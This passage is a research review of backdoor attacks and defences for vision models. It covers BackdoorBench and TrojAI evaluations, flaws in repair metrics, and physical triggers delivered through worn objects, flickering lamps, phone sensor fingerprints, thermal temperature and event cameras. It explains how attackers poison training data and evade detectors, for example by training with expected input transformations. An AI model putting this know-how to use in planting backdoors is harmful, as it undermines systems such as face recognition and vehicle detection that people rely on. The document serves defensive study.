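On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence to combine a low attack success rate (at most 1%) with usable clean accuracy (about 66% to 80%), and it did so on all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, however, its clean accuracy was about 12% even without poisoned data, so no defence in the study worked well on both datasets.

Abad and colleagues attribute the result to Metasift's ability to scale but did not test this explanation. One likely reason is that Metasift looks for a clean subset of the data before training, so it does not have to alter a finished network with settings chosen for small images. The amount of data may also matter, since ImageNet-1K has over 1,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, and a subset of it therefore leaves more to learn from.

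The comparison excluded PDB, AIBD and incompatibility clustering because they did not finish within ten hours. The successful runs in the main experiments took more than 170 days of computing time in total.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. For defence d, they took the ASR on each of the |D| datasets, measured its distance from the mean μ, and averaged over datasets and over E experiments:

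$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}-\mu_{d,e}\big|$$

If the ASR after repair is 5% on two datasets and 95% on the third, the mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 30 and 60 points, and the score is their average, 40. The score measures only how consistent the results are, so a defence that failed completely on every dataset would score zero. I-BAU was among the three most consistent defences, but it left an ImageNet-1K network that was almost always wrong.

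### Narcissus and other sources of variation

The Narcissus results are informative about defences only on CIFAR-100, because without any defence the attack's average ASR was at most 0.2% on MNIST and 1.7% on ImageNet-1K. A clean-label attacker can poison only about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, even by altering a whole class. This may explain the failure there, but not on MNIST, where one class is about a tenth of the data. AdvDoor also failed on both datasets.

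On CIFAR-100, Narcissus had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 69% across the four architectures. AIBD and Metasift reduced it the most but left clean accuracy below 10%. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. It reduced the ASR to about 22%, but clean accuracy fell from 80% to about 53%. None of the study's three model detectors (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN) flagged Narcissus, although they found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on several architectures.

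The architecture also made a large difference. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 7% across attacks on DenseNet-121 but 51% on the vision transformer. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely by chance for more than half of the defences. Many papers report only a single run, which can therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

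### Comparing a repair with a never-poisoned twin

Even a fair benchmark can mislead readers about why a repair lowers accuracy. If clean accuracy falls from 92% to 90% after a repair, the repair might have damaged any model, including one with no backdoor, but readers will probably attribute the drop to removing the backdoor.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate these effects by training a twin of each backdoored model. The twin has the same training recipe and random seed but essentially no poison, and it goes through the same repair. If Q is clean accuracy and R is the repair, the two costs are

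$$c_{\text{reported}} = Q(\text{backdoored}) - Q(R(\text{backdoored})), \qquad c_{\text{tare}} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(R(\text{twin}))$$

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted from the total to find the weight of the contents. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on data with up to ten poisoned images. Xu, Xu and Zhu used a twin as a control only if its attack success rate was below 5%.

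Of eight defences tested on CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor, seven also lowered the accuracy of a twin model trained on clean data, by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, destroyed the twin's accuracy, probably because it makes a network unlearn the images it fitted fastest, which in a clean dataset are ordinary images.

Fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 2.10 points and its twin's by only 0.13, so the other 1.97 points depend on the poison. Xu, Xu and Zhu do not attribute this difference to removing the backdoor, because the backdoored model was already about two points less accurate than its twin before the repair, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that gap from the effect of removal. I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy by more than the entire loss reported for the method.

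The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of a never-poisoned model by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it. Defenders with small collections of sensor data would be closer to the 1% case, so losses measured with plenty of photographs may understate theirs.

### The learning-rate error

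Some repairs on BackdoorBench seem to improve clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu traced this to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Training normally ends with a low rate so that the network can settle. For the WaNet, input-aware and BPP attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first rate reduction for pass 100 through the data, just as training ends. The attacks' original code trains for 600 to 1,000 passes, and the benchmark shortened the training without moving the reduction earlier.

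These models are therefore not fully trained when the repair begins. Fine-tuning completes their training and raises their accuracy, which makes it look as though the repair does not reduce accuracy. To confirm the cause, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped the training schedules of BadNets and WaNet and changed nothing else. The table gives the average effect of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD on the matching models that were never poisoned.

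| Training recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, original | Falls | 93.71% | −0.50 points |
| BadNets, exchanged | Stays constant | 91.09% | +2.08 points |
| WaNet, original | Stays constant | 91.50% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet, exchanged | Falls | 94.18% | −0.78 points |

In all 44 training runs, the direction of the change depended on the training schedule, not the attack. Xu, Xu and Zhu read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found that two of them, on the methods TSBD and CGD, relied on these undertrained models for their claim to repair a model without lowering its accuracy. Both methods also raised the accuracy of models that had never been poisoned.

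The error distorts comparisons between attacks, but not the ranking of defences against the same attack, because those defences all start from the same model. It also distorts any claim that a repair improves a model. Someone who receives an undertrained model does benefit from the repair, but further training would produce the same gain whether or not the model had a backdoor.

### Losses that the average conceals

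Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, examined how repair affects individual classes. They tested fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and a newer method called D3 on three image datasets, giving each method 5% of the training data as clean images. Each repair produced several candidate models. From those with an ASR of at most 10%, Song and colleagues chose the one with the highest clean accuracy, as an ordinary defender would. Only then did they calculate the loss for each class c:

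$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

A_c is the accuracy on clean images of class c. The reported measures are the largest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst-affected 20% of classes. In a dataset of 100 equally sized classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.52 points, and small gains in other classes can offset that drop completely.

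| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss, worst 20% of classes | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 points | 8.78 points | 15.53 points |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 points | 12.43 points | 52.00 points |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 points | 11.13 points | 25.00 points |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware, Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 points | 3.60 points | 9.67 points |
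| German traffic signs, input-aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 points | 6.60 points | 25.19 points |

After the I-BAU repair on traffic signs, the usual scores were good, with an ASR below 1% and higher overall accuracy. But accuracy on one type of sign fell by about 25 points on average, which could be dangerous in a vehicle.

The 52-point loss was in the attacker's target class. ANP removes neurons that easily push images towards that class, and the model may depend on the same neurons to recognise real images of it. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so a defender cannot rely on checking only a few classes known to be vulnerable.

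Some of these losses are probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a few changed predictions move a class's accuracy by several points, and the largest loss among the 100 classes will look bad after almost any retraining. Chance might account for much of a ten-point loss, but it is a poor explanation for a loss of 52 points. Song and colleagues compared each model only with its own state before repair. Retraining an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would show how much of the damage comes from retraining alone, and whether Fine-Pruning's gain of 5.17 points came from an undertrained starting model.

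### The US TrojAI programme

The largest official test was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final findings of the programme, which calls backdoors "trojans". Research teams submitted backdoor detectors, and NIST and other evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models withheld from the teams, which made it harder to tune a detector to the test. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added object detectors, language models and cybersecurity tools.

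Two approaches to detection emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the defender had a set of other models for reference. It was much weaker on large models. Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, was slower but, according to the final report, "arguably the most successful approach". One participating team found that a backdoored model's response usually changes slowly around triggered images, which helps a gradient-based search find the trigger. The team then built an attack, GRASP, that evades such searches by altering this rate of change.

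Some detectors also need many models to learn from. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, an inversion method trained on clean and backdoored models, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. A defender can produce thousands of small image classifiers, but would find it much harder to produce that many networks for a rare sensor.

False alarms were a recurring problem because clean models can have "natural trojans", patterns that nobody planted but that push images towards a class. For example, a model may have learned to associate cows with grass. The Ex-Ray method checks whether a reconstructed trigger merely reproduces the normal differences between two classes. Its designers report that it raised the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

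A person who inspects a reconstructed trigger may not recognise it either. Members of the programme entered a method called FEUD in a 2024 competition, where 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options. Respondents recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time. They identified triggers that gave the whole image the texture of elephant skin or wood grain 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. FEUD still had the second-best average in the competition.

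Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is still unsolved. Repairs reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean.

### Defences tested on more than one kind of data

The survey by Abad and colleagues also gives a first indication of which defences might work beyond photographs. It counts 140 defences tested on a single kind of data, such as images, text or sound, and 20 tested on several. Outputs from different sensors do not count as different kinds. Of the 20, 70% work in parameter space, compared with 44% of the 140. Some defences belong to more than one category, so the rows below overlap. The numbers of defences are calculated from the published percentages.

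| Where the defence looks | Tested on one kind of data | Tested on several | Share tested on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Feature space | 33 | 3 | 8% |
| Parameter space | 62 | 14 | 18% |

Abad and colleagues suggest that access to the weights makes a defence more broadly applicable. It at least makes a defence easier to run, because code that only reads or prunes weights does not depend on the format of the input. Input-space methods can fail to run because of that format. UNICORN, for example, did not run on MNIST's single-channel images without modification, and many thermal images also have one channel.

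The count shows where researchers tested their defences, but not how well the defences worked there. Researchers are also more likely to publish results on a second kind of data if those results are good, and they may have adjusted the settings for each kind. I-BAU, a parameter-space method, failed with its default settings when the data changed from small photographs to larger ones.

Reese and colleagues provide more direct evidence from TrojAI, reporting that a detector that worked well for one kind of AI often failed when moved to another, such as from images to language. The general idea usually carried over, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Moving from colour photographs to thermal images is a smaller change, since both are grids of pixels and can use the same networks. LiDAR point clouds and event streams differ more from photographs and often use different networks.

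## Triggers delivered through ordinary and thermal cameras, 2020–2026

Nearly all the results so far come from triggers that experimenters wrote into image files, where the trigger's pixels can be identical every time. An attacker who works through a camera can't control the trigger as exactly, because its size depends on its distance from the lens, its colour on the lighting and its position on where the camera points. But the attacker no longer needs access to the file, because the trigger is a real part of the scene. Two early papers seemed to disagree about whether delivering triggers through a camera helps the attacker or the defender.

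### Everyday objects as triggers

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures, indoors and outdoors, of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. For each attack, they labelled some of the pictures of people wearing one object with the target person's name and used them to adapt a pretrained face-recognition network. The attacker controls some of the training data but not the training process.

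With 25% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) for six of the objects ranged from 81% to 100% on three networks. The paper reports that all six exceeded 90%, but white tape reached only 81% on one network. The test pictures include the target person, so a model without a backdoor has an ASR of about 10%.

The earrings were less effective triggers, with an attack success rate between 58% and 85%, and they lowered clean accuracy to 63% on one network. Their position was the cause, because face-recognition networks rely mainly on the centre of the face and learn little from an object at its edge. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. Moving the other objects off the face lowered it to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana.

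Networks trained on pictures with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones, so the attacker does not need photographs of people wearing the object.

### Four defences against worn objects

Wenger and colleagues tested four of the 2018–2019 defences, with STRIP set to reject 5% of clean images.

| Object | Models that Neural Cleanse flagged | Poisoned images that spectral signatures found | Poisoned images that activation clustering found | Triggered images that STRIP caught |
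|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. After spectral filtering and retraining, the ASR fell by less than 2%.

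According to Wenger and colleagues, the two training-set filters failed because faces with a trigger object activated many of the same neurons as clean faces, perhaps because the pretrained network already had features for things like glasses. A digital patch stands out because the network has no such features for it.

The filters may also have failed because there was too much poison. The dataset had 535 clean pictures, and 80% of them, about 43 per person, went into training. Poisoning 25% of the training set means adding about 143 pictures under the target's name, which makes roughly three quarters of the target class poison. Both filters rely on poison being a minority of the class, and Tamang found that they stop working when it reaches half, even with a plain white square as the trigger. The experiment therefore can't show that real objects defeat these filters.

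The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are better evidence, since neither depends on the share of poisoned data in this way. Neural Cleanse has trouble with large triggers, but it also missed the tattoos, which are small. It probably missed them because it searches for one mask at fixed pixel positions, while a tattoo appears in a slightly different place in every photograph. Wenger and colleagues think STRIP failed because an ordinary object fades when STRIP blends the picture with another one. They didn't test Fine-Pruning because it needs clean data that their defender would not have.

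### Triggers that change position or colour

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that common triggers are fragile. They backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a 3×3 black and grey square, always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them made little difference.

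This suggested a defence that needs very little computation, which is to transform every image before the model sees it. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried flipping images left to right, and shrinking them by four pixels and padding them at random back to their original size. They then used the same transformations in the attack, training networks on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk. The table gives the ASR on a ResNet-34. "Consistent" is a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger.

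| Attack | No defence | Flipping | Shrinking and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| BadNets, trained with transformations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended, trained with transformations | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Consistent, trained with transformations | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Against the ordinary BadNets attack, flipping reduced clean accuracy by half a point and shrinking reduced it by 2.7 points. Neither defence helped against the attacks trained with transformations. Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed some of the triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with transformations, unlike the ordinary one, gave the target label every time, but they showed only a handful of pictures.

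The two papers' results are consistent because their training data differed. Wenger and colleagues' volunteers wore the objects in different places and lighting, and the training procedure flipped, rotated and shifted the pictures, so the networks had to learn what sunglasses look like in general. When the trigger is a square that never moves, a network needs to learn only those particular pixels. A trigger therefore works through a camera if the training images already contain the kinds of variation that the camera will produce.

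This is a problem for defences that transform inputs, because a useful transformation has to leave clean images recognisable, and an attacker can guess most such transformations and train with them. Someone who poisons a dataset with photographs of a real object may get much of the same robustness without planning for it. Wenger and colleagues also tested images that they had blurred, compressed or added noise to, though they had done none of this in training. The sunglasses and bandana triggers still worked, even where clean accuracy visibly fell. With triggers like these, degrading the image may reduce accuracy for ordinary users before it stops the attack. A low ASR for a fixed patch, like the 1.5% above, mostly reflects how little the attacker prepared.

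### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

The next trigger exists only because of how cameras read an image. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the lines of pixels one after another instead of all at once. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) lit faces with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. The light that pixel j in line i collects is

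$$E_{ij} = a_{ij}\int_{s_i}^{s_i+d} L(t)\,dt$$

L(t) is the brightness of the light at time t, s_i is when line i's exposure starts, d is the length of the exposure, and a is the share of the light that reaches the pixel. Each line starts at a different moment, so some lines collect more light than others and the picture shows stripes. If d is a multiple of the flicker period, every line collects the same amount and the stripes vanish. Lamps of different colours, flickering separately, produce coloured stripes.

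The attack targets face recognition. The victim registers their face under the lamp, so the stored pictures have stripes and a correct label. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp and has up to three attempts to pass as the victim.

In simulations, Li, Wang and colleagues added stripes to half of the victim's 40 training pictures and retrained the network. With coloured stripes, the ASR was 88.6% on a dataset of 105 public figures and 86.0% on one of 1,283 people. They also tested face verification, in which a trained model compares a new picture with a stored one without being retrained. In those tests, coloured stripes had an ASR between 81.7% and 88.1% on one open model and two commercial systems.

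The only test with a real lamp covered verification, using two phones and five people who formed ten pairs of attacker and victim. The attack succeeded for one to four of the ten pairs. It weakened as the lamp moved away and failed at the largest distance tested. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that sensor noise, automatic exposure and differences between the faces and their simulation data explain the gap.

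The verification attack is also not a backdoor in the sense used so far, because the attacker tampers with the stored photograph and leaves the model unaltered. The model judges two striped faces to be alike partly because both have stripes. A defender who inspected the weights would find nothing wrong. Only the simulations involve a model that learned the trigger in training.

Li, Wang and colleagues used the public-figure data to test three defences against those retrained models. One is a pruning method that uses peak activations, and another is a filter designed to remove stripes. The filter assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

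| Defence | ASR, plain stripes | ASR, coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| Neural Cleanse, repair with reconstructed trigger | 53.0% | 79.0% |
| Pruning by peak activation | about 75% | about 80% |
| Stripe removal | 25.5% | 79.8% |

The triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed looked quite different from the stripes. The stripes cover the whole picture and move with the timing of each exposure, so no small fixed mask can match them. Checking labels doesn't help either, because the victim really is in the picture. Stripe removal worked fairly well on plain stripes, but with coloured ones it cut the victim's own recognition rate from 97.5% to 90.0% for little benefit. Rejecting all striped pictures would turn away honest users, because ordinary fluorescent lamps can also cause stripes.

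### The fingerprint of one phone

Guo and Qian built a backdoor whose trigger is the faint texture that a phone's hardware defects and colour processing leave throughout every picture, so it needs nothing added to the scene.

Their dataset has 21,500 pictures. 20,000 show objects from the model's ten classes, and half of those were used for training. The other 1,500 show objects outside the ten classes and were used to test whether the backdoor depends on the subject. It did not appear to, since the ASR on these unfamiliar objects was between 94.9% and 99.9%, although only 150 of these pictures came from the trigger phone. The ten phones were all different models, so the experiment can't show whether the backdoor responds only to one particular phone or to any phone of the same model.

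Guo and Qian tried four defences, and the results are less clear than their conclusion that the attack withstands them:

- Fine-tuning at first lowered both clean accuracy and the ASR sharply, but both returned to above 90%. It is odd that training on clean pictures would restore a backdoor, and the paper doesn't explain it.
- Pruning left the ASR at 95% until about the 40th round, while the ASR of a BadNets patch fell to zero by the 32nd.
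- Neural attention distillation (NAD) left an ASR of 94.0%. It also left 99.6% for BadNets, so the chosen settings were probably too mild to remove any backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse gave indices of 2.1 and 2.7 for the two special networks that first learn the backdoor. Guo and Qian used a threshold of 2.5, but the usual threshold of 2 would have flagged both. The standard networks that the attacker would actually hand over scored lower and passed at 2.5.

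Neural Cleanse looks for a patch, but this attack doesn't use one. To reproduce the trigger, the defender would need to turn a photograph from one phone into a photograph from another, and no single mask and pattern can do that for every picture. FeatureRE and UNICORN can search for changes to the whole image, so they might come closer, but Guo and Qian did not test them.

They also left out every defence that examines individual pictures, arguing that nobody had altered a pixel. That reason is insufficient, because such defences look for unusual features or labels, regardless of who put the features there. A defender with access to the training data could find the poison by counting the labels for each camera, if the files record which camera took each picture. Resizing or compressing the input might also damage the fingerprint, but this too remains untested.

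### The temperature of an object

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects emit, which rises with their temperature, and produces a picture in shades of grey. Bright stickers and printed patterns largely disappear in it. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, therefore used an object's temperature as the trigger. They modelled the grey value p of a pixel as

$$p = \Lambda T^{4} + \Phi$$

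where T is the temperature and Λ and Φ are constants fitted to the camera. The fitted constants give sensible grey values only if T is in degrees Celsius, whereas the physical law for emitted radiation uses absolute temperature. The equation is therefore a calibration curve for one camera, and may not hold for another.

The task is object detection, in which the model draws a box around each car or person and labels it. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model labels cars as people or misses them. The trigger is either on the car itself or a single warm or cool object that affects every car within a certain distance. The ASR here is the share of cars that the model recognised without the trigger but misclassified or missed with it.

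With 10% or 20% of the training images poisoned, the first version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.0% to 97.5% on three object detectors and two public thermal image datasets. The second version's ASR ranged from 81.6% to 98.0%. When Yin and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the images, the first version's ASR was 52.8%.

The attacker can also switch the trigger on and off by heating or cooling the object. At first, triggers at the wrong temperature still activated the backdoor more than half the time. Yin and colleagues solved this by adding correctly labelled training images that showed the trigger at the wrong temperature, much as Nguyen and Tran had done with random warps in WaNet.

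They then recorded video with a real heated signboard at a car park and a traffic intersection. The ASR was between 94.3% and 98.4% when the trigger should have worked and at most 9.4% when it should not, so the object's presence alone rarely confused the model. But the images were frames from a few videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the car park the camera repeated the same route, and in the tests of the second version it stood at the roadside with the trigger at a fixed position. The results therefore don't show how the backdoor would perform on a new street or in different weather.

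The defences were pruning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse. The pruning methods could reduce the attack success rate to 63.3%, but accuracy fell from 78.3% to 26.2% for people and from 81.7% to 42.7% for cars. The backdoor seems to share neurons with the normal task. However, pruning a clean object detector equally hard might do similar damage, and Yin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

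The Neural Cleanse test is even less informative about thermal data. The method expects one label per image, so Yin and colleagues cropped the objects from the pictures and treated the crops as a classification dataset. The class "car" had an anomaly index of 1.22 for the first version of the attack and 1.77 for the second, both below the threshold of 2. But the attack in the main experiments made the model label cars as people, so the target class was "person", and the index for "car" doesn't show whether "person" stood out. In the second version, the trigger is beside the car, so the crops of cars exclude the place where it would appear.

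In a thermal image, this trigger is a uniform grey block, simpler than many patterns Neural Cleanse has found in photographs. It most clearly breaks Neural Cleanse's assumption that the model gives one answer per image. A fairer test of whether the sensor matters would use the same trigger against a thermal image classifier, or compare thermal and colour object detectors with equivalent backdoors.

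### Checks at the sensor

Some defences could work before an image reaches the model. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, from September 2026, describes a check that uses pixels already present in many cameras. Manufacturers shield a few columns of the sensor from light, and the camera uses their output to set its black level. These pixels should show only faint noise. Electromagnetic interference strong enough to disturb the picture usually disturbs them too, so a sudden jump in their values suggests an attack.

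Suppose the noise in a row stays at or below x with probability N(x), and the detector raises an alarm above a threshold θ. An attacker whose signal raises the shielded pixels by δ in each of r rows goes unnoticed with probability

$$\big(N(\theta-\delta)\big)^r$$

If each row has a 50% chance of passing, ten rows all pass about once in a thousand attempts. This assumes the rows are independent, which is only roughly true.

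The researchers tested four sensors, covering part of the normal image area with opaque material because most cameras do not give users access to the shielded pixels. The AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.996. At the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%. One sensor had a rate of 2.7%, which at 30 frames a second means a false alarm roughly every 1.2 seconds. The researchers propose a vote over several frames and calculate that the chance of missing an attack in 30 consecutive frames is practically zero. They treat the frames as independent, but a signal too weak to register in one frame will probably be too weak in the next.

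The main experiments measured whether the detector picked up interference, and did not involve backdoored models. The detector should catch electromagnetic interference used as a trigger if the signal reaches the shielded pixels, whatever the model has learned. Unlike nearly every other defence, it needs no clean training data and no knowledge of the model.

By the same design, the check should miss all the triggers described above, because it tests whether the camera recorded the scene faithfully, and these triggers appear in faithful recordings. Sunglasses and flickering light reach the sensor through the lens, so the shielded pixels stay dark. The phone's fingerprint is part of how that phone always takes pictures, so it doesn't register as a change. A thermal camera has a different kind of sensor, and even if the check were adapted to it, the trigger would be an object that really is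 warm.

Other measures at the camera would have to suit the trigger. A shutter that exposes the whole image at once would remove the stripes, though light can also trigger backdoors in models for event cameras. A colour camera beside the thermal one could still detect a car that the thermal model misses, unless the attacker has prepared for both sensors. Researchers have already used stickers against systems that combine a camera with LiDAR.

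## Event cameras and spiking networks, 2022–2026

Event cameras differ from ordinary cameras more than thermal cameras do, because they don't produce images. Researchers often pair them with spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose neurons also work differently from those the defences were designed for. Between 2023 and 2025, two research teams adapted six defences developed for photographs to SNNs. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether such defences work with another sensor.

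### What an event camera records

Each pixel of an event camera works independently. It stores the brightness it last reported, on a logarithmic scale, and compares the incoming light with that value. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the pixel sends an event and stores the new brightness. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Event Trojan*, write an event as

$$e_k = (x_k,\; y_k,\; t_k,\; p_k)$$

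where x and y are the pixel's position, t is the time and p is the polarity, which is +1 if the pixel became brighter and −1 if it became darker. Because the scale is logarithmic, the pixel responds to ratios. A rise from 10 to 12 units of light counts the same as a rise from 100 to 120.

A fixed event camera produces a stream of events along the edges of a moving car, but almost none for a parked one. Researchers usually divide the stream into short time slices and combine the events in each slice into a frame before giving it to a network. In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) used 16 frames per recording and described each pixel in a frame as having four possible states: no event, an increase in brightness, a decrease, or both. By comparison, a colour photograph has 256 levels in each of three channels.

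Most of the experiments use four datasets. Three of them, N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, are event-camera recordings of existing images, with either the image or the camera moving to produce events. The fourth, DVS128-Gesture, contains live recordings of 29 people making 11 hand gestures, with 1,176 recordings for training and 288 for testing.

### Neurons that send spikes

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number. A spiking neuron outputs 1 or 0 at each time step, and it has a memory, its membrane potential. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the usual model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, as follows:

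$$H_t = V_{t-1} + \frac1\tau\Big(X_t - (V_{t-1}-V_{\text{reset}})\Big)$$

$$S_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_t \ge V_{\text{threshold}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad V_t = H_t\,(1-S_t) + V_{\text{reset}}\,S_t$$

X is the input, H is the potential after the input arrives, S is the output, and V is the potential the neuron carries into the next step. The constant τ sets how quickly the potential leaks.

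Suppose τ is 2, the threshold is 1 and the reset value is 0. With a constant input of 1.2, the potential rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. The neuron then fires and its potential returns to 0. With a constant input of 0.8, the potential rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on towards 0.8, and the neuron never fires.

The network predicts the class whose output neurons have the highest firing rate, which is the share of time steps in which a neuron fires. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 when it fires. This jump has no useful gradient, so training substitutes a smooth approximation. Defences that search by gradient, such as Neural Cleanse, have to use the same approximation.

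### Four triggers in Sneaky Spikes

Abad and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a training provider who can alter the data, the labels and the training itself. They worked only with files and did not try to produce a trigger in front of a camera. They tested four kinds:

- The static trigger is a square that stays in the same place, with the same polarity, in all 16 frames.
- The moving trigger is a square that shifts by two pixels from one frame to the next.
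- The smart trigger is a moving square that is confined to the busiest or quietest part of the picture, with a polarity chosen to suit that part.
- The dynamic trigger is a faint pattern that a second spiking network generates separately for every recording and every frame, much like Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack on photographs.

The static and moving square triggers came from a short 2022 paper that tested no defences. Both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 100%, but the static square had to cover 10% of the frame on CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128-Gesture. The smart trigger did not work on DVS128-Gesture. The dynamic trigger's ASR was 100% in every setting on N-MNIST and at least 95% in nearly every setting on DVS128-Gesture. On CIFAR10-DVS, it was lower when the pattern was faintest.

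The limit γ sets how much the dynamic trigger can change any value in a frame, and its faintest setting in the attack experiments was 0.01. An event camera records whole events, so no scene could produce changes this small, and the trigger can exist only in a file. A defender might be able to remove it by rounding every value to the nearest whole number, provided that earlier processing had not already introduced fractions.

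Abad and colleagues also asked 25 people with some background in deep learning to pick the altered image from a set of four DVS128-Gesture images. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Trigger | People who found it |
|---|---|
| Static | 50.6% |
| Moving | 73.3% |
| Smart | 84% |
| Dynamic, γ = 0.1 | 96% |
| Dynamic, γ = 0.01 | 4% |

The moving and smart triggers were easier to find than the plain static square, although they were designed partly for stealth. The last figure, one person in 25, is surprisingly low. About six should have succeeded by luck, and a result that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps something in one of the clean images drew people's attention. Although the exact figure means little, the study supports the claim that people can't see the faintest trigger.

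### Three image defences on event data

Abad and colleagues tried ABS first, and only on static triggers, since they expected it to fail on triggers that move or change. They altered the code to process all the frames of a recording together. ABS flagged a clean model as backdoored. On every dataset, it flagged the backdoored model but identified the wrong target class. They attribute this to the missing ReLU functions, since spiking neurons have no continuous curve for ABS to examine.

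STRIP blends each input with clean ones and rejects it if the model stays too sure of its answer. The paper applies this defence to recordings by blending them frame by frame. In some settings the clean recordings had lower entropy than the triggered ones, the reverse of the pattern STRIP relies on. In the others the two groups overlapped. The paper's statement that the low entropies allow "reasonably confident differentiation" between clean and triggered samples contradicts both findings.

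Blending may itself weaken a trigger here. If it averages two recordings, a neuron that received an input of 1.2 from the trigger receives only 0.6 from it, plus whatever the other recording adds. In the example above, 0.6 alone would never make the neuron fire.

The entropies were also very small, around 0.01 compared with about 1 for CIFAR-10 photographs. A ten-class model that gives one class a probability of 99.9% has an entropy of about 0.015 bits, so a value near 0.01 would mean that the network was almost certain about nearly every blend. The method used to turn spikes into probabilities may explain part of this. Li and colleagues describe the common method, a softmax of the firing rates, which raises e to the power of each rate and divides by the total. Because firing rates lie between 0 and 1, this method cannot produce such low entropies with ten classes. Even if one output neuron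 fires at every step and the other nine never fire, the most likely class gets a probability of only 0.23, and the entropy is 3.2 bits. Abad and colleagues evidently used another conversion or scaling, so the hundredfold difference in entropy between photographs and event data is not a safe measure of how the data differ.

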